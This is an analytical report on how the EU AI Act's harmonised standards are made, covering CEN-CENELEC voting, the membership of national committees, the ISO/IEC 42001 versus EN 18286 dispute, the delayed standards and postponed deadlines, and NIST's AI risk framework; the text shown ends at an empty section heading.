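CEN and CENELEC have members from outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. In 2022 EU lawmakers amended Regulation 1025/2012, the law on standardisation, to reserve certain decisions for national bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The change has applied since 9 July 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023) and covers only work that the European Commission has requested, such as the standards for the AI Act. For that work, only EEA members decide whether to accept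 the request, which new projects to start, and whether to adopt, revise or withdraw a standard.

CEN and CENELEC still let members outside the EEA vote on requested standards, but they count each vote twice, once for all members and once for the EEA members alone.

Suppose that Germany, France and the Netherlands vote against a requested standard in CEN and every other member votes for it. The draft easily reaches 55% of the votes in both counts, so population decides the result. The three countries have about 170 million people, which is roughly 27% of the population of all CEN countries but 37% of the EEA's. The draft therefore passes the first count, which covers all CEN countries, with about 73% of the population behind it, but fails the second, which covers only the EEA, with about 63%.

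Because of the double count, the result is "pending" and the first result is not final, as it still is for standards that the Commission has not requested. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, the technical committee should discuss a pending draft within two weeks and send its advice to the technical boards, which oversee all the committees. If the boards cannot agree, their EEA members decide by a weighted vote.

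Conversely, CEN adopts a draft that EEA members approve even if it fails among all members, as the ordinary rules also allow. The amendment stopped the other members' votes from passing a draft that fails within the EEA, but it gave EEA members no new power to push one through.

The two counts also determine who has to adopt the standard. If it passes both, BSI must adopt it as a British standard even if BSI voted against it. If it passes only the EEA count, BSI has to adopt it only if it voted in favour.

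The amendment applies to decisions, but most of the influence over a text comes earlier. British experts and people who work for companies based outside Europe can still draft and comment. One JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about being the only European in some meetings. CEN-CENELEC expects a wider revision of Regulation 1025/2012, in which lawmakers could revisit the question.

### Who sits on the national committees

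Votes on the AI Act standards depend on the mirror committees of the EEA countries, and few of these committees publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory examined the French and Dutch committees, which do, as well as the British one. Of the British committee's 89 members, over half came from industry, about a fifth were academics and two came from civil society. Amazon, Google, Huawei, IBM, Meta and Microsoft all had seats.

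The Dutch committee listed 52 members, of whom 30 (58%) came from industry. It included more branches of Philips than civil society organisations. The group gave shares but no total for France. More than half of AFNOR's committee came from industry, 18% were academics and researchers, and 4% came from civil society. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM each had several participants.

Government bodies make up a much larger share of India's committee than they do in the European figures, and consumer groups are even rarer. The membership page of BIS's *LITD 30-Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee* had 43 entries in November 2026. Seven were universities and similar institutions, seven were central or state government bodies, and none was a consumer group. BIS classified only five entries as industry, but seven of the 11 it left unclassified are also companies.

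Civil society groups, like companies, can influence the vote by joining national delegations. People from the non-profit SaferAI did so at JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, which had about 200 participants from 22 European countries. But a large company can cover more countries than a civil society group can. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that in a large company's place he would send his best people to Germany and France and then "echo everywhere".

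Official records make coordination between national delegations hard to detect. SC 42's resolutions list the editor Raghavendra Bhat under India but omit his employer, Intel. His case does not show coordination, but anyone looking for it would have to find every delegate's employer in another source.

The most sensitive post is head of delegation, the person who speaks for the country at the plenary. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft employees regularly head at least three of the national delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's. The group also gives the counterargument that heads of delegation have no individual authority and that the rules require them to present the position their mirror committee reached by consensus.

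The rule limits how delegates vote, because colleagues at home can compare the vote with what they agreed, but it has less effect on everything else. Heads of delegation usually have the time to be active in the mirror committee, so they help to form the position they later present. They also choose the tone and timing. "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object," one JTC 21 expert said. Corporate Europe Observatory did not identify a vote in which a Microsoft employee had departed from a national position.

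### Entry, the state and public money

In much of Europe, a company pays a membership fee to the national body and then asks to join the delegation, according to Camille Dornier, formerly of BEUC. The fee is not a serious obstacle for a multinational, but it is harder to afford for a small organisation, whose experts usually also have to pay for their own travel. People can comment on a European draft during the public enquiry without joining anything.

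Applicants to India's LITD 30 committee normally start as invitees, and the committee decides on full membership after seeing what they contribute. It also asks organisations that have missed two meetings to confirm their interest, and recommends removing those that do not answer. Google's Indian subsidiary became an invitee in May 2024 and was still listed as one in November 2026. Employees of Apple and IBM became invitees in October 2024, but neither company was on the November 2026 list.

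A seat on one of India's technical committees is valuable because India draws its experts for ISO and IEC from these committees, as Garg (2024) explained for BIS. The trial period makes it harder to pack a committee just before an important vote, as companies did in some countries when ISO considered Microsoft's document format, but it also means a newcomer with relevant expertise may have to wait.

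The state's role varies just as much. BSI, DIN, AFNOR and ANSI are private organisations that their governments recognise. ANSI also runs SC 42's secretariat, and in that role it has to set national positions aside. BIS is part of the Indian government, and its AI committee, LITD 30, has moved closer to the ministries. In 2024, when a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay chaired the committee, members decided to ask the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology to take a more active part. By November 2026 an official of that ministry chaired it.

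China plans its AI standards at national level. A General Group, set up in 2018 under a State Council plan, sets policy for AI standards and decides which committee handles which subject. Below it is the Chinese mirror committee, which has 17 working groups. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reported that more than 600 people attended the committee's annual standards week in Beijing in July 2025, and that about 2,000 experts and committee members took part in the working group discussions.

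The General Group announced five priorities that week: benchmarks for computing power, evaluation of large models, guidance on choosing and using them, robots and other AI with a physical body, and agent protocols. So Chinese delegates know which subjects matter to the government before any international draft exists. It is less clear how much this helps them abroad. In Versailles nine months earlier, China had fewer editors up for renewal than Germany or the United Kingdom, and only one new project.

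Public money pays for some of the preparation. In December 2025 AFNOR was using funding from an EU agency to develop training materials for current and future members of JTC 21, and was asking participants what obstacles they had met. BIS has a training institute for standards work, commissions research and employs student interns. One of the interns' topics in 2024 was the de-identification of training data, which was also the subject of an Indian proposal at SC 42. BIS sometimes pays for travel too. PrintWeek's *Prof Baral attends 38th ISO/TC 130 meet in Seoul* (2025) describes how BIS helped the head of an Indian delegation attend a meeting on printing standards.

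India says it wants a larger part in writing the rules. Tech Observer's *BIS Holds National Workshop to Draft India's AI, Robotics Standards* reports that the government used the workshop to call for home-grown standards that reflect the country's social and cultural diversity. India also hosted SC 42's plenary in New Delhi in spring 2025. Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* reports that more than 350 experts from 70 countries attended, and that Nidhi Khare, a senior government official, said India was ready for a greater role.

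BIS had started preparing its members the previous October. It told them a large Indian delegation would be effective only if the delegates had already worked in SC 42's groups, and gave them until the end of that month to choose projects, preferably ones still early in drafting.

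## ISO/IEC 42001 and Europe's own quality management standard

In 2023, a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for AI management systems. Some experts wanted JTC 21 to use it for the Act's rules on quality management. After a long dispute, the committee wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, which now has legal effect. Europe also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, but a provider that follows it gains no presumption of conformity.

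### What each text requires

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation pursues its goals and checks its progress. ISO/IEC 42001 describes such a system for AI. The organisation must define what the system covers, commit its leadership to a policy, plan how to deal with risks, provide competent staff, carry out its plans, review the results and keep improving. An annex lists controls, for example on data, and the organisation selects the ones that suit its circumstances. Any organisation that provides or uses AI can adopt the standard, so both the developer of a hiring tool and a bank that buys it can seek a certificate.

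Article 17 of the AI Act applies only to providers of high-risk systems, meaning those who develop such a system, or have one developed, and supply or use it under their own name. It lists 13 elements that the provider's quality management system must contain. In a webinar on EN 18286, BSI (2026) compared several of these elements with ISO/IEC 42001. The table shows that comparison alongside the enquiry draft of EN 18286.

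| Element of Article 17 | ISO/IEC 42001, according to BSI | Enquiry draft of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing equivalent | A documented strategy that covers the Act's essential requirements |
| Design and testing of each AI system | Requirements for processes, with selectable controls | Test plans with limits for acceptable results; validation before release |
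| Data management | Selectable controls | Documented procedures from acquisition to disposal |
| Monitoring after release | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each system for as long as it is in use |
| Reporting serious incidents | Nothing equivalent | Reports within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing equivalent | Procedures for communicating with national and other authorities |

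BSI sells both standards and certification services, so it has a reason to present ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard as complementary. But the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 newsletter, for which a trade union confederation provides the secretariat, also reported that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all the AI Act's quality management requirements.

One expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry lobbying had often kept international AI standards at the level of recommendations. That complaint applies less to ISO/IEC 42001 than to other standards, because it contains requirements that an auditor can check. But those requirements apply mainly to the organisation. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, said that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes while the AI Act deals with products, and that the two "do not fit together very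 well". A company could run its AI management system exactly as planned and still sell a hiring tool that discriminates.

### Two notions of risk

The deeper disagreement was about the word "risk". In ISO/IEC 42001, according to the European Commission, it means risk to the organisation, whereas in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN's enquiry draft follows the Act and defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm includes injury to health and interference with a person's fundamental rights.

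Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The company finds in testing that the tool marks down older people, and that about 200 qualified applicants a year lose an interview as a result. Fixing the fault would cost €300,000. The company's lawyers estimate a 5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost €2 million, which is an expected loss of €100,000.

If the company considers only the risk to its own finances, it may leave the fault alone, because the repair costs three times the expected loss. The Act's notion of risk concerns what happens to the 200 people, however unlikely a lawsuit is. Under the draft, the provider is to consider how many people a system affects, whether anyone can undo the harm and whether some groups are disproportionately at risk. Rejected applicants rarely learn why they failed, so most of them could not undo the harm.

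The contrast is smaller in practice. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. A conscientious company would therefore find the 200 applicants under either standard, and it could make fair treatment one of its objectives. But the international standard gives the company more discretion when fairness and profit conflict. The expert from both committees said that the international definition would have let companies inappropriately "balance off profit against human rights". The Act also leaves a gap, because it requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" but does not define how much discrimination, if any, that allows.

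The European draft addresses both kinds of risk. One clause covers the risk that the quality management system itself will not work as intended. Another requires a separate risk management system to protect people, and a note warns providers not to confuse the two.

The European drafters defined risk in terms of harm, an approach ISO and IEC had long used for product safety. They took their definition of "hazard" from an ISO/IEC guide on safety and their definition of "risk control" from another on medical devices. ISO and IEC's management standards followed a different approach, and the dispute in JTC 21 was partly about which approach suited a law that regulates AI as a product.

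In an example about recruitment tools, the draft calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives about which effects to investigate. But the clause this example illustrates says only that the provider "should consider" consultation. The company in the example could therefore decide against consulting any workers and still claim to follow the standard.

### The dispute in JTC 21

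Adopting an international text would have been normal. According to a December 2023 CEN-CENELEC report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's directly from IEC. In JTC 21, more than a third of the standards under development closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. An agreement with ISO also gives "appropriate priority" to cooperation, provided that the international standards meet European legislative and market requirements, so both supporters and opponents of ISO/IEC 42001 could rely on it.

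The international text also had a practical advantage for companies that sell in Europe, Asia and North America, which would rather run one management system than several. Hallensleben said that global companies wanted European standards to be as close as possible to international ones. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties accepted that this helps companies operating in several jurisdictions, but saw little benefit for small firms.

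Marta Janczarski of Microsoft edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42 and also became the editor of the quality management item in JTC 21. The expert who sat on both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the international standard for the Act. Other experts objected that it did not match European requirements. They eventually agreed to start a European project and go through the text line by line, changing the international wording only where they had to.

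According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of this work by more than a year of the 29 months between the Commission's order and the public enquiry. Some interviewees suspected that large technology companies had caused such delays on purpose, to keep the work at the international level. The published evidence is thin, consisting of their suspicions and an account of what the companies preferred. The Commission had also placed its order before lawmakers finished the AI Act, so for part of those 29 months the experts were comparing ISO/IEC 42001 with a law that could still change.

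The Commission sided with the critics. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC 42001 did not align with the Act, giving the notion of risk as an example. A year later, it replied to the European Ombudsman that it had found "foundational differences" in the understanding of risk and in the overall objectives of the two management systems, and had ruled the international standard unsuitable for Article 17. It did not say when it made that assessment. The Joint Research Centre had already warned in 2023 that important elements of the international work were not fully aligned with the Act.

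According to the expert from both committees, nobody in SC 42 challenged the definition of risk until it came up in JTC 21 in connection with the law. By then ISO and IEC had built a series of AI standards on that definition, so an earlier challenge might have been easier for the critics.

### Two standards adopted in 2026

The enquiry on the separate European draft, prEN 18286, closed on 22 January 2026, and the formal vote closed 20 weeks later. The vote would have taken eight of those weeks, leaving the working group about 12 to deal with the comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July, and the Commission cited it in October. It was then still the only harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026).

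After the enquiry, the drafters changed the scope from organisations that provide AI systems in general. The final standard is "primarily intended" for organisations that supply high-risk systems or put them into service, according to CEN's catalogue record. The new scope also drops the word "improvement" from its description of the quality management system. ISO's management standards routinely include continual improvement, so this may be another small departure from ISO/IEC 42001, although the scope alone doesn't show whether the clauses on improvement changed. The comments that led to these changes are confidential, so outsiders can't tell who asked for them.

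Meanwhile, the same working group was handling the European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001. That project started on 10 February 2025, according to DIN's project record, a month after the Commission's criticism became public. This looks like a compromise: supporters of the international standard got a European edition, and its critics kept it separate from the Act. The available records don't include the committee's reasons.

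That enquiry ran from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026. The finished standard, Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), is dated 18 March, five weeks after the enquiry closed and almost four months before EN 18286 was adopted. It was finished quickly because the working group had nothing to redraft. According to BSI, the 2026 edition has no technical differences from the 2023 one.

The catalogue of Estonia's national standards body lists the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 as valid from 1 April 2026, with "None" under "Directives or regulations" (EVS, 2026). National bodies must generally adopt the European edition too, but a provider can't use it to claim the presumption of conformity with Article 17.

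### How much of the international text survived

The enquiry draft of EN 18286 marks what its authors took from ISO/IEC 42001. Its requirements fall into 30 numbered subclauses, and notes in five of them acknowledge the international standard as a source:

- the duties of top management;
- the quality policy;
- the quality objectives;
- the handling of failures to meet requirements;
- the reporting of concerns by staff.

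The European draft changes nearly all of this material. Only one short passage, on the records a provider must keep when it fails to meet a requirement, is identical to the international text. The subclauses on policy and objectives keep much of the structure but tie the content to the law. The draft also redefines "quality" as meeting regulatory requirements, whereas in ISO 9001 it includes what customers expect.

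The count of five subclauses out of 30 probably understates the resemblance between the two standards. The ISO/IEC Directives contain a common template for ISO's management standards, and the European draft took 16 of its 30 definitions of management terms from the Directives. Its clause on staff competence also follows the template closely but has no note citing it. An annex matches most of the draft's main clauses to clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, but lists no counterpart for the strategy for regulatory compliance or for the clause on operation and control, which covers incident reports and monitoring after release.

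A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 will recognise how the European standard organises leadership, planning, training and review, and can probably adapt its policies and staff training records. It will have to do more new work on the parts that cover individual products and dealings with the authorities, which are also the parts most specific to the EU AI Act.

The template weakens the case for crediting Microsoft with the overlap. Any editor of an ISO management standard would have used the same structure, and JTC 21 could have taken much of it from ISO 9001 if ISO/IEC 42001 had never existed. The passage on reporting concerns is more specific to AI. It describes a way for staff to raise concerns about the provider's role in an AI system, with the option of anonymity and protection from reprisals. That is hardly a concession to industry, but under the European draft a provider "can"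 set up such a process and has no duty to do so.

### Who gained anyway

Certification bodies can now sell audits for two standards. In its webinar, BSI described EN 18286 as "not a replacement for 42001" but as an additional layer for the Act. The two texts support that description, which also serves BSI's commercial interest in selling both audits. If JTC 21 had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, one certificate might have served both purposes.

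The AI Act creates limited demand for certificates because providers of most high-risk systems may assess their own compliance and do not have to hire an outside auditor to benefit from EN 18286. Sales of certificates will depend largely on customers, insurers and investors who want independent proof.

In July 2026, BSI promoted EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity" with the AI Act, about three months before the standard had that effect. The early claim probably did little harm, because the duties on hiring tools and similar systems do not apply until 2 December 2027. But a buyer could also have concluded that the standard covers the whole Act, when it covers only quality management.

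Companies that obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate early could show it to customers while the text of the European standard was still in dispute. The delay may have made the certificate more valuable, because for about two and a half years companies that wanted to show they managed AI responsibly had no finished European standard to follow. This benefit went to every certified company, including those that had never sent an expert to SC 42.

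Buyers may gain less from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than they think. It shows that an auditor has examined how a supplier manages AI, but not that the supplier's hiring tool treats older applicants fairly or that the supplier has a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities on time. An employer that wants evidence of compliance with the Act would do better to ask how the supplier meets Article 17 and to see the tool's instructions and test results. The certificate is still useful for purposes outside the Act's high-risk rules, such as checking how a company manages the AI it buys from others.

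### What early drafting bought

Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 had a finished text, rules that favoured international work and an editor who knew the subject from both committees. These advantages made their standard the starting point for discussion in JTC 21, and opponents had to explain why each departure from it was necessary. As a result, the European draft kept some of its wording, and the two standards became easier for companies to use together.

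The editor's position did not secure the presumption of conformity, which would have let a certified company rely on its existing system to meet Article 17. Janczarski edited both standards, but the European one departed from the international one on the central question, as would be expected if the editor was following the working group's instructions. Corporate Europe Observatory does not identify any sentence in either standard that Microsoft obtained against the wishes of the other experts.

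The AI Act lists what a quality management system must contain, so critics of adopting ISO/IEC 42001 could argue from the law as well as from their own preferences. The Commission also decides whether to cite a standard, so even if a majority in JTC 21 had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act, it might have had no legal effect. Without the Commission's check, the critics would probably have found it much harder to oppose the standard, given how often CEN and CENELEC adopt international texts.

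Their success is still incomplete. The enquiry draft offers a presumption of conformity with the risk management part of Article 17 only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9 of the Act. In October 2026, JTC 21 was still developing a separate standard for that system, prEN 18228, from which the draft takes its definitions of risk and harm.

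## Late standards and the postponed AI Act deadlines

The risk management standard and others were still unfinished in October 2026. The European Commission originally wanted every standard for high-risk AI by 30 April 2025, which would have given companies 15 months to apply them before their duties began on 2 August 2026. CEN and CENELEC finished none in time. In July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

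### From the first request to the new law

The Commission's first timetable allowed 23 months for the standards, which was tight. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) cites a CEN figure of 28.5 months for the median time between a Commission request and a finished standard.

In June 2025 the Commission issued a revised request with a later deadline, but sources disagree on the date. European Parliament Research gives August 2025. Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, gave August 2026 in slides for national officials, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025). JTC 21 had no standards ready by August 2025 and only EN 18286 by August 2026.

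The September 2025 slides also projected that the first standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. National governments therefore knew, about ten months ahead, that companies might have to comply before any standard existed.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the high-risk duties only once standards or other support tools were available. Under that plan, finishing the standards could have made the duties start sooner, so a company that wanted more time would have had reason to hope for slow progress in JTC 21.

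Lawmakers dropped the link between the duties and the standards in their May 2026 compromise and set fixed dates instead, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). The European Union published the final text, Regulation 2026/1744, in the Official Journal on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline. Article 1(40) sets the two new dates without any condition about standards. In the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, lawmakers give the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the change. They also call on the Commission to have support for companies in place "in due time", but the duties on hiring tools begin on 2 December 2027 even if it doesn't.

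### The emergency measures of October 2025

Before the Commission made its proposal, CEN and CENELEC had tried to speed up the work. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the working groups had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. Two weeks later the boards went further, with measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls exceptional and temporary.

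The boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups responsible would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. The boards also allowed publication without a formal vote if a draft passed its enquiry. Comments that would normally lead to changes and a formal vote could wait for the next version.

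CEN-CENELEC defended the package as a balance between speed and inclusiveness. It said the enquiry would stay open to everyone and that the boards had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment. Commission officials supported the measures at JTC 21's plenary in November. According to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, some experts in the working groups raised concerns, and the committee's chair drew up an implementation plan in response. The committee's newsletter gives no details of either.

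Three things might have worried them. A working group has less influence over a nearly finished draft than over one it writes itself. A preference for already active experts favours organisations that can afford to attend regularly. And a national body that objects to only one clause of a draft would have to choose between voting against the whole text and accepting the clause until the next version.

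EN 18286 did go to a formal vote. Publishing it straight after the enquiry would have saved most of the 20 weeks until that vote closed, but the narrower scope that the drafters settled on in the meantime would have had to wait for a second edition.

JTC 21's risk management group had already set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks so that it could finish the main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, now lists a draft checklist of AI risks, which is probably the same project. The checklist is to be a technical report, which sets no requirements and so is unlikely to carry a presumption of conformity.

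### The status of each standard

According to European Parliament Research, every requested standard except EN 18286 was still in development on 21 October 2026. The emergency measures were meant to make them available by the end of the year. The table gives the last detailed account of each, mostly from the CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 newsletter of December 2025. The 2026 dates were plans, and some may have slipped.

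| Subject | Document | Last detailed status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In legal effect since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | More than 400 reconsideration requests under review; draft due in mid-December 2025 |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry planned for 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Enquiry planned for 11 February 2026 |
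| Logging, technical detail | ISO/IEC 24970 | In enquiry until 10 February 2026 |
| Accuracy of language systems | ISO/IEC 23282 | Committee draft open for comment until 12 December 2025 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Working draft open for comment until 17 December 2025 |
| Quality and governance of datasets | Number not given | Working draft expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |
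| Bias | Number not given | Working draft expected in late 2025 or early 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Number not given | Full redraft after a Commission review |
| Conformity assessment | Number not given | New draft due in December 2025; enquiry planned by February 2026 |

The Luxembourg fact sheet, which lists EN 18286 as published, still shows prEN 18228 and prEN 18229-1 as drafts.

The cybersecurity draft shows a problem with the shortcut. The Commission found that the text needed a series of improvements before it could carry a presumption of conformity. If CEN and CENELEC had published it straight after an enquiry, the finished standard might have had no legal effect. The Commission now plans to check every requested draft before its enquiry, which should catch such faults while the experts can still correct them.

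The new law also requires the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws together. According to the recitals, these should build on the harmonised standards already cited for the AI Act, but only one had been cited as of October.

### Why the standards were late

Commission officials told the November 2025 plenary that a shortage of technical expertise was largely to blame for the delay. The committee has more than 300 experts, according to Kilian and colleagues, but Danish Standards told governments that many of them were new to drafting standards. The newsletter contains signs of the same problem. The group working on datasets was still appealing for contributions in December 2025, and JTC 21 had to relaunch the editorial team for conformity assessment.

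The standards were also difficult to write. Danish Standards described the texts as highly complex and the first of their kind, and said that agreement among so many interests took time. The standards depend on one another. For example, making a hiring tool more accurate at predicting past decisions may also make it repeat past discrimination, so the experts on accuracy and on bias need compatible requirements. JTC 21 set up a forum to look for gaps and contradictions between its drafts.

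At CEN's median pace, a standard requested in May 2023 would have been ready around October 2025, about five months after the Commission's deadline. EN 18286 took nearly 38 months, nine more than the median, and the others were still unpublished in October 2026, after 41 months. This rough comparison suggests that the short timetable explains the first missed deadline but only a small part of the later delay.

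The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on the quality management standard, but JTC 21 finished that standard before the others. The dispute can therefore explain the lateness of the others only indirectly. The same working group is responsible for risk management and conformity assessment, so arguing about quality management left its members less time for those two standards.

There is weaker evidence that anyone slowed the work deliberately, mainly the suspicions of some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees. The 400 reconsideration requests on risk management could be a delaying tactic, or they could come from people reading an important text closely. To tell which, outsiders would need to know who sent the requests and how many the group accepted. In October 2025 the working group agreed unanimously on the enquiry draft for quality management, so nobody was still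 opposing that text.

The best-supported explanations for the delay are therefore that there were too few experienced drafters and that the task was unusually hard. Both explanations come from the Commission and Danish Standards, which each had some responsibility for the timetable and might prefer explanations that blame nobody. Still, the state of the individual drafts is consistent with what they said.

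### Who gains and who loses

The best evidence on how much time companies needed comes from a March 2025 study by Kilian and colleagues. They interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, from start-ups to large corporations and public bodies, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They found that companies needed at least twelve months after the standards were published before their duties under the AI Act began, but would have about six.

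The sample is small, and Robert Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members stood to gain from an extension. Kilian also runs an AI testing company, which could lose business if the duties start later. A year is still a believable estimate, because JTC 21 was preparing about 35 documents for the Act.

By that measure, the postponement may still be too short. Companies have more than 13 months to apply EN 18286 before December 2027. To leave a full year for the other standards, the Commission would have had to cite them by 2 December 2026, but they were still in development six weeks before that date. If CEN and CENELEC adopted them all on the last day of 2026, and the Commission took three months to cite them, as it did with EN 18286, sellers of hiring software would have about eight months to apply them and makers of medical devices about 16.

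Small firms have the most trouble with late standards. At typical prices of €100 to €300 each, all 35 documents would cost €3,500 to €10,500, before any compliance work. Kilian and colleagues point out that large companies also gain knowledge from sitting on the committees. A company with an expert on JTC 21 can start preparing from the working drafts, while a start-up outside the committee has to wait for the enquiry and falls further behind each month a draft stays confidential.

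The postponed deadlines help almost every company with duties for high-risk AI systems, which the late standards do not. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI for credit scoring, were relieved. Banks still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot, starting in August 2026.

The delay also lets some sellers avoid the high-risk duties after they take effect. The duties apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a hiring tool for private employers in November 2027 may therefore keep selling the same model for years without meeting them. Under the old timetable, it would have had to launch before August 2026 to qualify for the same exemption. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August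 2030 in any case. Frequent updates will probably end the exemption for many products, but companies now have a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes.

The missing standards could be expensive for some manufacturers. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can still do this only if harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system, from risk management to cybersecurity. EN 18286 covers none of these. If the requirements are still not covered in August 2028, these manufacturers will have to hire an outside assessor, and certification bodies will gain the business.

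Postponement disadvantages the people these systems assess. When CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, the standard for quality management systems, they promised consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, but providers of hiring tools have no duty to run such a system until December 2027. A tool that wrongly denied interviews to 200 older applicants a year would affect about 270 people during the 16-month postponement. EU law already prohibits such discrimination, but applicants have to wait longer for the tests and records that could help them discover it.

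Postponement also disappointed people who think the Act demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had mainly given itself more time. The changes do include some lasting relief, such as letting all small and medium-sized firms meet the quality management duty in a simplified way previously open only to the very smallest.

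### What the Commission can do without the standards

Under the new law, the Commission must publish guidance by 1 August 2027 on how companies can combine the AI Act's duties with those in existing product laws. Guidance on monitoring systems after release, with an optional template, is due a month later. JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of the future standards so that companies can start planning. These documents may save a company some legal fees, but following them does not give it a presumption of conformity.

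Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself, under Article 41 of the AI Act, when suitable harmonised standards are missing. Kilian and colleagues explain that the Commission may use this power if the standards bodies miss its deadline, but not if it expects to publish a harmonised standard in the time it would take to adopt the specifications. CEN and CENELEC have now missed the deadline for most of the requested standards, but they can still weaken the case for common specifications by showing that a draft is nearly ready.

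The Commission seems not to have adopted common specifications by July 2026, since the recitals of the new law list them among the tools that were late. Adopting them would take the final decision away from the national bodies, and companies and campaign groups with experts on JTC 21 would lose much of the advantage of being there, so everyone on the committee has a reason to finish. But the Commission would need people who can write precise requirements for datasets, bias and cybersecurity, and it says there are too few of them.

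## NIST's risk framework and its initiative on AI agents

The European Commission has so far left the drafting of AI standards to CEN and CENELEC. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, writes its own guidance on AI and invites the public to comment. NIST usually posts the comments online, so outsiders can see who asked for what, which they can't do for JTC 21.

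### How NIST wrote the AI RMF

In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to produce the AI RMF. NIST started in July 2021 with a request for information, a list of questions published before there is a draft. It followed with a concept paper in December 2021 and full drafts in March and August 2022. NIST took comments on all three, held three workshops, and released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST's online introduction, *AI Risk Management Framework*, counts more than 240 contributing organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government, but gives no figure for each group.

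The core of the framework is four functions. For an employer that uses a tool to rank job applicants, they would work roughly like this:

- **Govern:** the employer decides who is responsible for the tool and what rules staff must follow.
- **Map:** it works out what the tool is for and whom it could harm.
- **Measure:** it tests the tool, for example to see whether it marks down older people.
- **Manage:** it decides which faults to fix first and whether to keep using the tool.

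The "Govern" function covers the whole organisation, while the other three functions can apply to a single system. The framework doesn't set how much risk is acceptable, so two employers could both follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

The March 2022 draft of NIST's framework sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles. The August draft replaced these with a single list of seven characteristics, such as "safe" and "privacy-enhanced", and version 1.0 kept that approach. The change followed a round of comments. However, NIST, unlike an ISO committee, does not have to answer every comment, so commenters who got a change they requested usually can't prove that their request was the reason.

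The clearest outside contributions to the AI RMF come from published texts. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) credits its description of an AI system to a recommendation of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and to ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's standard on AI terminology. It takes its descriptions of sustainability and professional responsibility from an SC 42 report on ethics. An expert who worked on those documents therefore had some influence on the framework, perhaps without writing to NIST.

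NIST has since added to the framework. In July 2024 it published a profile for generative AI, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. In April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

### Legal value in Texas and Colorado

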